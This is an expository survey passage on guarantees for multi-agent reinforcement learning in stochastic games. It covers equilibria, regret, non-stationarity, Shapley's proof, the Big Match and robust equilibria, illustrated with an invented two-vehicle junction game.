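# Guarantees and robustness for multi-agent learning in stochastic games

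## What a stochastic game is and what a guarantee on learned behaviour promises

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of several agents who act repeatedly in an environment that their actions change. At each stage, the environment is in some state and every agent picks an action. The state and the actions determine each agent's payoff at that stage and the probability of each possible next state. Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille describe it in *Stochastic games* (2015) as the first general dynamic model of a game. Computer scientists often call it a Markov game.

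Much of the current interest comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs improve their behaviour by trial and error in a shared environment. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang, 2021) mentions board games, robot arms that work together, autonomous vehicles in traffic and automated warehouses. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) adds cybersecurity and economic policy, and argues that uses where reliability is critical need algorithms with strong formal guarantees. The word "guarantee" covers several quite different claims, and some definitions are needed to tell them apart.

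### The model and its two special cases

A stochastic game has $n$ agents, a finite set of states, and a finite set of actions for each agent. Write $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ for the joint action, meaning everybody's choices at one stage. Agent $i$ earns $r_i(s,a)$ when the agents play $a$ in state $s$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$. In the discounted version each agent tries to maximise

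$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_i(s_k, a_k)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later payoffs. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a payoff of 1 at every stage for ever adds up to $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The other common convention, which Foster and colleagues use, drops the discount and stops the game after a fixed number of stages, the horizon. The agents then play many such episodes and learn between them.

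A stochastic game with only one state is an ordinary one-shot game, which the agents may play many times, because their actions cannot change the state. With only one agent, it is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, traces all the difficulty of the multi-agent case to two changes in that single-agent model: the action becomes a tuple with one entry per agent, and the reward becomes a list with one number per agent. An agent in a Markov decision process already has to trade payoff now against better states later. In a stochastic game, the other agents' actions also affect both its payoff and the next state.

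### The junction game

A small invented example, meant as an illustration and not as a model of real traffic, will carry most of the definitions. Two vehicles meet at the same junction over and over. The state is either Clear or Gridlock. In Clear, each vehicle chooses Push or Yield:

- If both yield, each earns 2.
- If one pushes, it earns 3 and the other earns 1.
- If both push, each earns 3, and the state moves to Gridlock, which pays 0 for ever.

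The discount factor is 0.9. Within a single stage, Push always pays more than Yield: 3 rather than 2 when the other vehicle yields, and 3 rather than 1 when it pushes. But if the other vehicle pushes at every stage, Push earns 3 once and then nothing, while Yield earns 1 at every stage, for a discounted total of 10.

The quantity missing from the single-stage comparison is the continuation value, the expected payoff still to come from a state under given policies. If $V_i(s')$ denotes it, the real stakes at a stage are

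$$Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_i(s')\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{s'}$ is the average over possible next states, each weighted by its probability after the agents play $a$ in state $s$.

At every state, then, the agents play something like a one-shot game with payoffs $Q_i$, but the $Q_i$ depend on how everyone will behave later.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. It is stationary if it looks only at the current state ("in Clear, yield"). A Markov policy may look at the stage number too ("push on even stages, yield on odd ones"), and a history-dependent policy may use everything the agent has seen so far. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independently chosen policies $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ from which no single agent gains by deviating:

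$$V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{(\pi_i',\, \pi_{-i})} \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative policy } \pi_i',$$

with $\pi_{-i}$ standing for the policies of everyone else.

The junction game has exactly three stationary equilibria, two of which have fixed roles. In the first, vehicle A always pushes and vehicle B always yields, so A earns $3/0.1 = 30$ and B earns 10. A would earn less by yielding, and B would earn 3 instead of 10 by pushing. The second swaps the vehicles' roles. If both vehicles always yield, they are not in equilibrium, because either could earn 30 instead of 20 by switching to Push. Nor are they in equilibrium if both always push, because either would earn more by yielding.

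That leaves random play. Suppose B pushes with probability $q$ whenever the state is Clear, and let $v$ be what Clear is worth to A. If A pushes, it gets 3 and sees another Clear stage only when B has yielded, so its payoff is $3 + 0.9(1-q)v$. If A yields, it gets $2-q$ on average and the state stays Clear, for a payoff of $2 - q + 0.9v$. A will randomise only if both expressions equal $v$. Yielding then gives $v = 20 - 10q$, and substituting this into the expression for pushing gives

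$$9q^2 - 17q + 1 = 0,$$

whose only root between 0 and 1 is $q \approx 0.061$. So each vehicle pushes about 6% of the time and earns about 19.4. There is no lopsided version: A randomises only if B pushes with exactly this probability, and the same holds with the vehicles exchanged.

In this symmetric equilibrium both vehicles push at the same stage with probability $q^2 \approx 0.0037$. Gridlock therefore arrives after about 270 stages on average, and with probability about 31% within the first hundred. It arrives eventually with certainty. Neither vehicle can do better by changing its own policy, so this is a perfectly good equilibrium and also a guaranteed disaster. Discounting is part of the reason: a loss 270 stages away carries a weight of less than a trillionth. (If 0.9 stands instead for the chance that the encounter goes on for another stage, gridlock strikes before the encounter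 ends in about 3.6% of cases. What counts as safe depends on what the discount factor represents.)

Richer policies enlarge the set of equilibria. The vehicles can use a Markov policy of taking turns pushing. They can also both yield under a history-dependent threat that if one vehicle pushes alone, it must yield at every later stage while the other pushes. A vehicle that breaks this arrangement earns $3 + 0.9 \times 10 = 12$, well below the 20 it would earn by continuing to yield.

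| What the vehicles do | Payoffs | Most that one vehicle could gain by deviating | Gridlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always yield | 20 and 20 | 10 | Never |
| One always pushes, the other always yields | 30 and 10 | 0 | Never |
| They take turns pushing | 20.5 and 19.5 | 0 | Never |
| Both yield, under the threat | 20 and 20 | 0 | Never |
| Each pushes with probability 0.061 | 19.4 and 19.4 | 0 | Certain in the end |
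| Both always push | 3 and 3 | 7 | After one stage |

The third column is the exploitability of the joint behaviour, the most that a best-responding agent could gain against it:

$$\max_i \, \max_{\pi_i'} \Big( V_i^{(\pi_i',\, \pi_{-i})} - V_i^{\pi} \Big).$$

Exploitability is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán also describes a version called NashConv, which sums the agents' gains. A low exploitability score is evidence that agents have little incentive to deviate, but it doesn't measure harm. In the table, one of the unexploitable behaviours always causes gridlock, while the most exploitable one never does.

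### Coordinated play and regret

Nash equilibrium requires the agents to randomise independently. Suppose instead that, before play begins, both vehicles watch a single fair coin toss that permanently assigns one of them the pushing role. Each then earns 20 in expectation, and gridlock never happens. If each vehicle tossed its own coin, they would both push at once with probability one quarter, and the expected payoff would drop to 15.75.

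The shared coin produces a coarse correlated equilibrium, or CCE: a joint distribution $P$ over play that no agent gains by abandoning before it sees its own recommendation. In symbols, for every agent $i$,

$$\max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{\pi_i' \times P_{-i}} - V_i^{P} \le \varepsilon,$$

where the other agents go on following their part of $P$, and $\varepsilon$ is zero for an exact equilibrium. To check the coin, imagine that a vehicle ignores it. Its best plan is to yield once, infer from its payoff of 1 or 2 whether the other vehicle is pushing, and then take the opposite role. That earns 10 or 29 with equal chance, 19.5 on average, so following the coin is better.

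CCE matters for learning because of its link to regret. Over $T$ episodes, an agent's regret is the gap between what it earned and what the best fixed policy would have earned in hindsight, against the same play by the others:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{i,T} = \max_{\pi_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( V_i^{(\pi_i,\, \pi_{-i}^{(t)})} - V_i^{\pi^{(t)}} \Big).$$

A learner has no regret if this gap, divided by $T$, goes to zero. Dividing by $T$ also turns the formula into the CCE condition for a random draw from the $T$ episodes. So every agent's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when the uniform mixture of their joint play over those episodes is a CCE to within $\varepsilon$, which is the equivalence Foster and colleagues start from. Because the mixture is over joint play, the agents again need a shared coin to draw from it later.

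Regret depends on which policies the "best fixed policy" can be chosen from. Suppose an opponent pushes at every step in half of the episodes and yields at every step in the rest. The best Markov policy is to always push, which earns an average of 16.5 per episode. A history-dependent policy that yields once and then adapts earns 19.5. A vehicle that averaged 17 would have no regret against the best Markov policy, but would earn 2.5 less per episode than the history-dependent one. Foster and colleagues measure regret against history-dependent policies for this reason.

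### Why the environment changes under each learner

If all the other agents keep to stationary policies, an agent can forget that it is in a game. Garrido-Merchán writes out the Markov decision process that it then faces, whose transition probabilities are

$$p_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big( \prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s) \Big)\, p(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}),$$

with a matching average for the payoffs. An optimal policy in that process is precisely a best response to the others, and any single-agent learning method applies. But the other agents' policies $\pi_j$ sit inside the formula. Once they learn, both the payoffs and the transitions move, although nobody has touched the rules of the game.

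The junction game illustrates this. If B pushes 2% of the time, A earns about 25.4 by always pushing and 19.8 by always yielding. If B pushes 20% of the time, A earns 10.7 by pushing and 18 by yielding. A's payoff for yielding falls slightly, but its chance of ending up in gridlock when it pushes rises tenfold, so yielding becomes the better choice. Two cautious vehicles that learn at the same time can each conclude, correctly given the data so far, that the other almost never pushes, and then both start pushing.

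The literature calls this problem non-stationarity. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that the same action in the same observed state can lead to different distributions of rewards and next states, and that the effect is stronger the less the agents know about each other's policies. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the effective transitions shift even if the environment itself stays the same. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays fixed, which invalidates the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent algorithms. These claims are about the model, so they don't need experimental support.

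The problem also differs from ordinary drift, such as a road surface wearing out, because the other vehicle responds to what the driver has learned. Garrido-Merchán points out that stored experience comes from a joint policy that no longer exists, so a learner that replays it is training against its opponents' past policies. A popular remedy is to train each agent's value estimates on all agents' actions. This stops the estimates from averaging over shifting opponents, but the joint policy keeps changing.

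The difficulty is greatest in independent learning, where each agent uses only the state, its own actions and its own payoffs. It remains in self-play, where every agent runs the same learning algorithm. But self-play restricts how the other agents can change, and many positive results depend on that restriction.

### Five promises

A theorem about learning in stochastic games may give any of several guarantees, none of which implies the next: that an equilibrium exists, that learning reaches it, that learning does so with bounded data and computation, that the result still holds against other opponents or when the model is wrong, or that harm stays below a stated level.

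The oldest and most general guarantee is that an equilibrium exists. Every discounted game with finitely many agents, states and actions has a stationary Nash equilibrium, a result that Ozdaglar and colleagues trace to Shapley for two-player zero-sum games (where one agent's gain is the other's loss) and to Fink and Takahashi in 1964 for the rest. The result does not determine which of the junction game's three equilibria the vehicles will play, or whether they will play any. Ozdaglar and colleagues illustrate this with a classroom game in which each student names a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to say 0. In experiments the average is around 30, and the students who reason that they should say 0 lose. When the game is repeated, the numbers move down towards 0.

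That drift is convergence, and theorems about it come with conditions. Ozdaglar and colleagues present a learning rule that provably reaches a stationary equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, provided that both players use it and that play visits every state infinitely often. The junction game breaks the visiting condition as soon as Gridlock occurs, since there is no way back to Clear. (It is not zero-sum either.)

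A convergence guarantee may apply to the policies in play or only to their average over time. Under some standard learning rules for zero-sum games, the average approaches equilibrium while the policies in play circle around it or spiral away. In one worked example by Garrido-Merchán, the divergence from equilibrium rose from 0.036 to 1.202 over two thousand steps while the return stayed at zero, so monitoring the return would not have revealed the problem. Convergence of the policies in play is called last-iterate convergence, and an engineer who deploys the final checkpoint of a training run needs this kind of guarantee.

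A convergence theorem may also describe only the limit, without bounding the number of stages needed to approach it, as is the case for zero-sum games. Bounds on data and computation have to be proved separately. Good bounds exist for one-shot games, where well-known algorithms keep regret after $T$ rounds to the order of $\sqrt{T}$, even against an adversary. The same algorithms apply to a stochastic game if it is treated as a huge one-shot game in which each "action" is a complete policy. But with two actions and only 20 states there are over a million deterministic stationary policies, and with 100 states there are about $10^{30}$. Foster and colleagues show that no cleverer method avoids this problem in general unless there are fast algorithms for PPAD-hard problems. These problems are at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, and nobody expects fast algorithms for them.

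Even when learning succeeds quickly and the vehicles settle into fixed roles, the learned policies can fail with new partners. Two pushing vehicles from different training runs produce gridlock after one stage, although each one's policy belongs to an equilibrium. The return from self-play cannot detect this because it measures a pair of policies together, not each policy alone.

Garrido-Merchán makes the same point with a two-state zero-sum game in which a particular row player earns 6.71 against a particular column player. The game's value, which the row player could guarantee against any opponent, is only 4.74. The same payoffs imply that the column player's best reply would hold this row policy to about −1.26. The policy is therefore exploitable by 6, even though it earned more than the game's value against the original column player.

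Errors in the model can have a similar effect. Suppose the yielding vehicle's brakes fail 1% of the time, making it push by accident. The other vehicle's best policy is still to always push, and its payoff falls only from 30 to about 27.5. But gridlock, which was impossible, is now certain to happen eventually, after 100 stages on average. In this example, the modelling error would leave a guarantee on payoff roughly intact but break a guarantee against gridlock.

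The discounted sum does not contain the probability of reaching Gridlock within $K$ stages, so a designer who wants to limit harm has to state the limit as a separate promise. The promise can be that this probability is at most $\delta$, or that play never enters certain states. It also matters when the limit starts to apply. The other four promises mostly concern what agents do after they have learned, or on average while they learn, but a vehicle that knows the junction only through its own trial and error has to experience both vehicles pushing to find out what happens.

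## Proving that an equilibrium exists, from 1953

Shapley's 1953 proof that every discounted two-player zero-sum game has a stationary equilibrium also shows how to compute one, unlike most later existence proofs.

We can put payoffs on a per-stage scale by multiplying discounted totals by $\lambda = 1-\gamma$. The current stage then has weight $\lambda$, and all later stages together have weight $1-\lambda$. A payoff of 1 at every stage is worth 1 whatever the discount factor, and the 30 and 10 of the junction game become 3 and 1. A player with a small $\lambda$ is patient, with an effective horizon of roughly $1/\lambda$ stages.

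### One matrix per state

Call the players Row and Column, and count payoffs from Row's side. Suppose for a moment that they knew Row's continuation value $v(s')$ for every state. In state $s$ they would then face an ordinary matrix game with entries

$$\lambda\, r(s,a,b) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a,b)\, v(s').$$

The value of a matrix game is the highest average payoff that Row can guarantee by randomising, which is also the lowest to which Column can hold Row. Let $(Tv)(s)$ be the value of the matrix in state $s$. Shapley's operator $T$ turns a list $v$ of guessed state values into a new list $Tv$, and it must leave the correct list unchanged.

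Exactly one such list exists, because $T$ is a contraction. If every entry of a matrix changes by at most $c$, its value changes by at most $c$, since each player's old mixture still guarantees the old value to within $c$. Two lists of guesses that differ by at most $d$ produce matrices whose entries differ by at most $(1-\lambda)d$. Hence

$$\max_s |(Tv)(s) - (Tw)(s)| \le (1-\lambda)\, \max_s |v(s) - w(s)|.$$

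Every application of $T$ shrinks the disagreement, so repeated application leads to the same list $v_\lambda$ from any starting guess.

Row can also guarantee the values in this list in the full game. Suppose Row plays the optimal mixture for each state's matrix. Then at every stage, whatever Column does, the weighted current payoff plus the weighted value of the next state is on average at least the value of the current state. Over $k$ stages, the expected weighted payoffs add up to at least $v_\lambda(s)$, apart from a remainder with weight $(1-\lambda)^k$, which vanishes as $k$ grows. The guarantee holds even if Column remembers everything and changes its behaviour at will, but Row has to know $\lambda$ to compute the mixtures.

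Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, gives a small example with one state in which choices matter:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 now, and the players choose again | 1 for ever |
| **Bottom** | 1 for ever | 0 for ever |

With $\lambda = 1/4$ and a guess $v$ for the starting state, the matrix has $0.75v$ in the top left corner, 1 in the two neighbouring corners and 0 in the last. Its value is $1/(2 - 0.75v)$. Three iterations from the lowest and the highest possible guess give:

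| Iteration | Starting from 0 | Starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.615 | 0.714 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.683 |

The true value is $2/3$, and Row secures it by playing Top two thirds of the time. In this game the error falls by about two thirds per step, while the contraction bound guarantees a fall of only a quarter. The bound weakens as $\lambda$ falls and the players become more patient. It guarantees that the error shrinks by a factor of 100 within 44 iterations at $\lambda = 0.1$ and within 459 at $\lambda = 0.01$, but it guarantees no reduction at $\lambda = 0$.

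For a game with a known number of stages, the same recursion runs backwards from the last stage. The optimal policies are then Markov rather than stationary, because the matrix depends on how many stages remain.

### Many agents and no single value

With three agents, or two whose interests are not exactly opposed, the matrices no longer have values. The existence theorem for finite one-shot games does not apply directly either because, as Ozdaglar and colleagues explain, policies that can depend on the whole history form an infinite-dimensional set.

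In 1964, Fink and Takahashi independently proved that a discounted equilibrium in stationary policies exists. In *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, Neyman (2026) gives a standard proof of a slightly more general theorem. The proof starts with any stationary policies for all agents and any list of continuation values. For each agent and state, the new continuation value is the best payoff available at the current stage if the others follow their policies and the future is worth the listed values. The possible new policies are all the mixed actions that achieve this payoff.

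This map sends a compact convex set into itself, and a mixture of best replies is also a best reply. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees a combination of policies and values that the map can return unchanged. At this fixed point, each agent plays a best reply, and the continuation values are those the policies produce.

The proof lacks the contraction, and a small invented example shows why. Two agents each pick A or B, and both receive 1 if both pick A and 0 otherwise. Both picking B is an equilibrium worth 0. If an agent instead receives a thousandth for picking A while the other picks B, A becomes strictly better whatever the other agent does, and the only remaining equilibrium is worth 1. Changing the payoffs by a thousandth has moved the equilibrium payoff by 1, which cannot happen to the value of a zero-sum matrix.

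So a state need not have a unique value (the junction game's stationary equilibria give the two agents 3 and 1, 1 and 3, or 1.94 each), and iterating the map need not converge. Rotating a disc, for example, leaves its centre fixed but brings no other point closer to it. An equilibrium policy also gives an agent a weaker guarantee than Row's optimal policy in a zero-sum game, which protects Row against every opponent. It is only a best reply to the other agents' equilibrium policies.

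### The Big Match

All this assumes that $\lambda$ is known. An agent that will act for a long but uncertain time would prefer a policy that is nearly optimal for every small $\lambda$.

Blackwell proved in 1962 that a single agent in a finite Markov decision process has a stationary policy that is exactly optimal for all sufficiently small $\lambda$. For two players with opposed interests, Bewley and Kohlberg showed in 1976 that at least the value $v_\lambda$ has a limit as $\lambda$ goes to 0, and that the values of the $n$-stage games approach the same limit as $n$ grows. In Renault's example the value is $1/(1+\sqrt{\lambda})$, which tends to 1. Row can also get close to 1 with a fixed policy, by playing Top with a probability slightly below one at every stage.

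A game that Gillette introduced in 1957, the Big Match, shows that a limit for the values does not always come with a simple policy to match. Row either continues or stops, and stopping fixes its payoff for ever:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 1 for ever | 0 for ever |
| **Continue** | 0 now, and the players choose again | 1 now, and the players choose again |

Row wants to stop at a stage when Column plays Left. Column can make stopping very bad for Row by playing Right, but then Row receives 1 at every stage where Row continues.

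Suppose that Row stops with probability $p$ and that the starting state is worth $v$. Row's payoff is

$$p + (1-p)(1-\lambda)v \ \text{ against Left}, \qquad (1-p)\big(\lambda + (1-\lambda)v\big) \ \text{ against Right}.$$

The two are equal when $p = (1-p)\lambda$, that is, $p = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, and setting both equal to $v$ gives $v = 1/2$. Column can hold Row to $1/2$ by tossing a fair coin at every stage, so the value is $1/2$ for every $\lambda$. A similar result holds when the payoffs are not symmetric. *The Big Match under translation-invariant charges* (2026) treats a version in which continuing against Right gives Row $\alpha$ instead of 1. The value is then $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, and Row's stopping probability is again roughly proportional to $\lambda$.

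Column's coin does not depend on $\lambda$, but Row's rule does, and it breaks down in the limit. As $\lambda$ goes to 0, the stopping probability goes to 0, and a Row player that never stops earns nothing against a Column player that always plays Left. Stopping at a fixed positive rate is no better, because Column can play Right until Row stops. If Row tunes its rule to $\lambda_0$ and the true weight is $\lambda$, the two payoff formulas show that it can guarantee only

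$$\frac{\min(\lambda_0, \lambda)}{\lambda_0 + \lambda}.$$

Misjudging the horizon by a factor of two lowers the guarantee from $1/2$ to $1/3$. A factor of ten lowers it to $1/11$.

Letting the stopping probability vary with time does not help. If Row is certain to stop eventually, Column plays Right throughout and Row ends up with 0 forever. If Row may never stop, there is a stage after which it almost certainly won't. Column plays Right until then and Left afterwards, and over a long enough horizon Row's average payoff falls almost to 0. The same argument applies to every policy that ignores Column's past actions, including all Markov policies. Grand-Clément and Vieille (2025), in *Playing against a stationary opponent*, add that no finite-memory policy works either.

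### Blackwell and Ferguson's counter

In 1968 Blackwell and Ferguson found a policy that does work. Row keeps a running count $m$ of how often Column has played Right minus how often it has played Left. At each stage it stops with probability

$$\frac{1}{(m + M + 1)^2},$$

where $M$ is a whole number that Row fixes in advance. With $M = 10$ Row starts by stopping 0.8% of the time. If Column has played Left five times more often than Right, the probability is 2.8%, and at ten times more often Row stops for certain. If Column keeps playing Right, the probability falls so quickly that Row has a $10/11$ chance of never stopping, and of collecting 1 at every stage. Renault explains the intuition: when Column plays Left often, Row has earned little but Column is running a large risk, so this is the time to gamble.

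Over $n$ stages Row's average payoff is at least

$$\frac{M}{2(M+1)} - \frac{M}{2n}$$

against any behaviour by Column. The proof is an induction on the number of stages left. If Row does not stop, a choice of Left turns the rest of the game into the same problem with $M-1$ in place of $M$, and a choice of Right turns it into the problem with $M+1$. Row continues with probability $M(M+2)/(M+1)^2$, so the leading terms for Left and Right are

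$$\frac{1}{(M+1)^2} + \frac{M(M+2)}{(M+1)^2}\cdot\frac{M-1}{2M} = \frac{M}{2(M+1)}, \qquad \frac{M(M+2)}{(M+1)^2}\cdot\frac{M+1}{2(M+2)} = \frac{M}{2(M+1)}.$$

The squared formula makes both choices equally good for Column, and the remaining terms stay within $M/(2n)$.

The bound extends to discounted payoffs because, as Neyman notes, any weighting in which later stages never count more than earlier ones is a mixture of $n$-stage averages. Averaging the bound over that mixture shows that Row gets at least $M/(2(M+1)) - M\lambda/2$.

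| True weight of the current stage | Stationary rule tuned to 0.01 | Counter with $M=10$ | Counter with $M=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.500 | at least 0.405 | at least 0.334 |
| 0.001 | 0.091 | at least 0.450 | at least 0.469 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | at least 0.454 | at least 0.482 |

If Row knows its horizon, it should use the tuned rule. If it knows only that the horizon is long, it should use the counting rule. A larger $M$ brings the eventual guarantee closer to $1/2$, but the game must be longer before the bound is useful. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the bound is vacuous even for $M=10$.

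Grand-Clément and Vieille asked what happens if Column can't adapt and must commit to a stationary policy. The question comes from single-agent problems in which an adversary fixes unknown transition probabilities once and for all. In the Big Match, the difficulty then disappears. Row tosses a coin at the first stage to decide whether to stop, continues for ever if it hasn't stopped, and earns $1/2$ for every $\lambda$.

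That simplicity is lost when the same paper gives Column a third action, which pays $1/2$ and keeps the game going whatever Row does. No Markov policy is then nearly optimal for all small $\lambda$, but a device with two internal states is enough. It plays one mixture for a random time and then switches to another. In another game of the same general type, Row must react to what it observes even against a stationary opponent.

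### Every zero-sum game has a uniform value

Blackwell and Ferguson's result implies that the Big Match has uniform value $1/2$. A number $v$ is the uniform value of a game if, for every tolerance $\varepsilon$, each player has a single policy that secures $v$ to within $\varepsilon$ in all sufficiently long games. The same policy then works for all sufficiently small $\lambda$.

The Big Match is an absorbing game, meaning that play can leave only one of its states. Kohlberg extended the result to all finite absorbing games in 1974, and *Time-Dependent Blackwell Approachability and Application to Absorbing Games* (2023) gives an alternative proof. In 1981 Mertens and Neyman proved that every finite two-player zero-sum stochastic game has a uniform value. This is close to the best one could hope for when the horizon is uncertain, because the player needs to know only that the game will last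 longer than some threshold. However, the player's policy may have to depend on the whole history of play.

Stationary policies are enough in some games. Liggett and Lippman showed this in 1969 for games in which only one player has a real choice in each state. Hoffman and Karp had proved it in 1966 for irreducible games, in which play keeps returning to the same set of states under all stationary policies. Irreducible games exclude irreversible events, such as gridlock in the junction game.

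### Uniform equilibrium and the open case

When agents' interests are not opposed, the corresponding notion is the uniform $\varepsilon$-equilibrium, a single set of policies from which no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, for all small enough $\lambda$ and all long enough finite games. The fixed roles in the junction game qualify, since neither vehicle can gain by deviating for any $\lambda$ up to $1/3$.

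Whether every finite stochastic game has such equilibria is one of the main open problems of the field. Vrieze and Thuijsman proved that they exist in two-player absorbing games in 1989, Solan in three-player absorbing games in 1999, and Vieille in all two-player games in 2000. Munk and Solan (2020), in *Sunspot Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Two-Dimensions Quitting Absorbing Games*, still list four-player absorbing games as open. For general games, the problem is open for three or more players. Fink and Takahashi's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium of these games for each $\lambda$, but the equilibrium may have to change with $\lambda$.

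A natural approach is to take a stationary equilibrium for each $\lambda$ and let $\lambda$ go to 0. If the game still ends under the limiting policies, those policies, with threats added, can often serve as the equilibrium. The Big Match shows the hard case, in which play ends under every discounted solution but never ends under the limiting policies. *The Modified Stochastic Games* (Solan, 2018) describes one way to handle this case, using an auxiliary game that caps each player's payoff in the non-absorbing state at the level to which the other players could hold that player. Equilibria of the auxiliary game then have limits that give every player at least this punishment level, so the threat of punishment can deter deviations. This method produced the three-player result for absorbing games, and Solan extends parts of it to games with several non-absorbing states.

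Outside coordination makes the problem easier. Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite stochastic game has a uniform correlated $\varepsilon$-equilibrium if a device can send each player a private message at every stage. This is stricter than the coarse correlated equilibrium that the shared coin gives in the junction game, because players see their messages before deciding whether to deviate. For absorbing games, Solan and Vohra showed that one private message to each player before play begins is enough. So a general existence theorem does cover agents with an uncertain horizon, provided that a trusted mediator can send them messages throughout the game.

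Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, prove that an equilibrium exists in a new case, without a mediator and for any number of players. In their games, players receive nothing until the game ends, and then each receives a positive payoff. Two joint actions that keep the game going are linked if they differ in only one player's action, and the links divide these joint actions into connected groups. A group is rectangular if it consists of all combinations of some set of actions for each player. The theorem covers games in which no group is rectangular.

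The junction game illustrates the shape of a non-rectangular group, though not the payoffs. Three of its four joint actions leave the state at Clear, and they form an L. From the corner of the L, where both vehicles yield, neither vehicle can end the game by changing its action alone, but the two can end it by changing together. Solan and Vieille show that such joint exits exist in a group exactly when it is not rectangular. They then build an equilibrium backwards, as a chain of blocks of stages. Each block has a positive chance of ending the game, and play within it is nearly an equilibrium if the players receive the next block's payoff when the game continues. Earlier papers had settled some games with a single rectangular group, under extra conditions. The remaining rectangular cases are open, as are games with payoffs before the game ends.

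### Discounting that is only roughly right

A uniform equilibrium deals with players who know only that they are very patient. Neyman asks more broadly whether agents can choose policies that tolerate a small error in the discounting, whatever the level of discounting. The paper, dated July 2026, allows any weights $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots$ that sum to 1, and measures the distance between two weightings by their largest difference at any single stage. So $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.001$ are close, since no stage's weight differs by more than 0.009, even though a mismatch between them makes the tuned rule in the Big Match fail badly.

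A set of policies is a robust $\varepsilon$-equilibrium for a set $U$ of weightings if

$$\text{payoff from any deviation under } u \ \le\ \text{payoff from the policies under } w + \varepsilon$$

for every agent and all $u$ and $w$ in $U$. The condition combines two demands: no agent can gain much by deviating under any weighting in the set, and the agents' payoffs hardly change across it. A game has robust equilibria if, for every $\varepsilon$, each sufficiently small set of weightings has one.

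The junction game has equilibria of both kinds. The fixed roles give payoffs of 3 and 1 for every $\lambda$ up to $1/3$. The symmetric random strategies, in which each vehicle pushes about 6% of the time, form an equilibrium only when $\lambda = 0.1$. If the vehicles use these strategies when their true weight is $0.01$, each receives 1.47 per stage but could receive 1.94 by always yielding.

Neyman's main theorem is that a finite game has robust equilibria exactly when it has a uniform equilibrium payoff. Robust equilibria therefore exist in all two-player games, three-player absorbing games, games in which only one agent has a choice in each state, and irreducible games. Whether they exist in all games with three or more players remains open. However, in every finite game, with any number of players, an agent that only wants to protect itself has a robust policy for the amount it can guarantee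 against all the others.

In the proof, the agent treats the game up to some cut-off stage as a finite one that ends with a payoff equal to the uniform value of the state it has reached. After the cut-off, it switches to a policy that is good for all patient weightings. The combined policy works for all weightings near a given one, and by compactness, finitely many such policies cover every possible weighting.

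In zero-sum games, a mixture of two nearly optimal policies is also nearly optimal, so Neyman can blend these policies to make behaviour change gradually with the discounting. More generally, a mixture of equilibria is not always an equilibrium, as the vehicles' separate coin tosses showed, but blending does work with a shared signal.

The word "nearly" matters because exactly optimal behaviour can change abruptly, even with a single agent. In Neyman's example, the agent can receive either 1 now and 0 at every later stage, or 0 now and 1 at every later stage. The best choice switches when the first stage's weight passes one half, but near that point the two choices have almost the same value.

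Markov policies are enough for any fixed weighting, but robustness can require history-dependent policies, as in the Big Match. Neyman relates this to the principle of ignoring sunk costs. An agent with one known objective can ignore past payoffs once it knows the current state, but one that must do well under several weightings at once may need to take past play into account. If play so far has gone well for some weightings, the agent can now favour the others.

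The results hold only when the weights do not rise over time and the players observe the state. Ziliotto's *General limit value in zero-sum stochastic games* (2014) shows that no policy for Row in the Big Match is nearly optimal for averages over all long windows, when a window may start at any stage. Neyman cites finite games with hidden states in which the values do not converge as the horizon grows, so robust policies cannot exist.

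The theorems also don't cover errors in the transition probabilities. Solan proved in 2003 that the uniform value of a finite zero-sum game changes continuously with these probabilities, as long as no impossible transition becomes possible. This condition matters in the junction game, where brake failures make a previously impossible gridlock possible. The pushing vehicle's best long-run average then drops from 3 to just under 2, no matter how rarely the brakes fail.

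Even under Solan's condition, the nearly optimal policies and the horizon they need may differ between transition models. Neyman leaves open whether one pair of policies and one horizon can work for all models close enough to the true one. If so, players would have policies that tolerate small errors in the transition probabilities and the discounting at the same time.

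## Q-learning with several agents and why it fails to settle, from 1994

Shapley's iteration needs the transition probabilities, which a learner usually lacks. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced for single agents in 1989, needs only experience. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action. When it takes action $a$ in state $s$, earns $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it updates

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,], \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a),$$

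where the step size $\alpha$ sets how far one observation moves the estimate. Each next state turns up as often as its probability dictates, so averaging over many visits replaces the sum over transition probabilities. The estimates converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks slowly enough. (Payoffs in this section are discounted totals again, so the fixed roles in the junction game are worth 30 and 10.)

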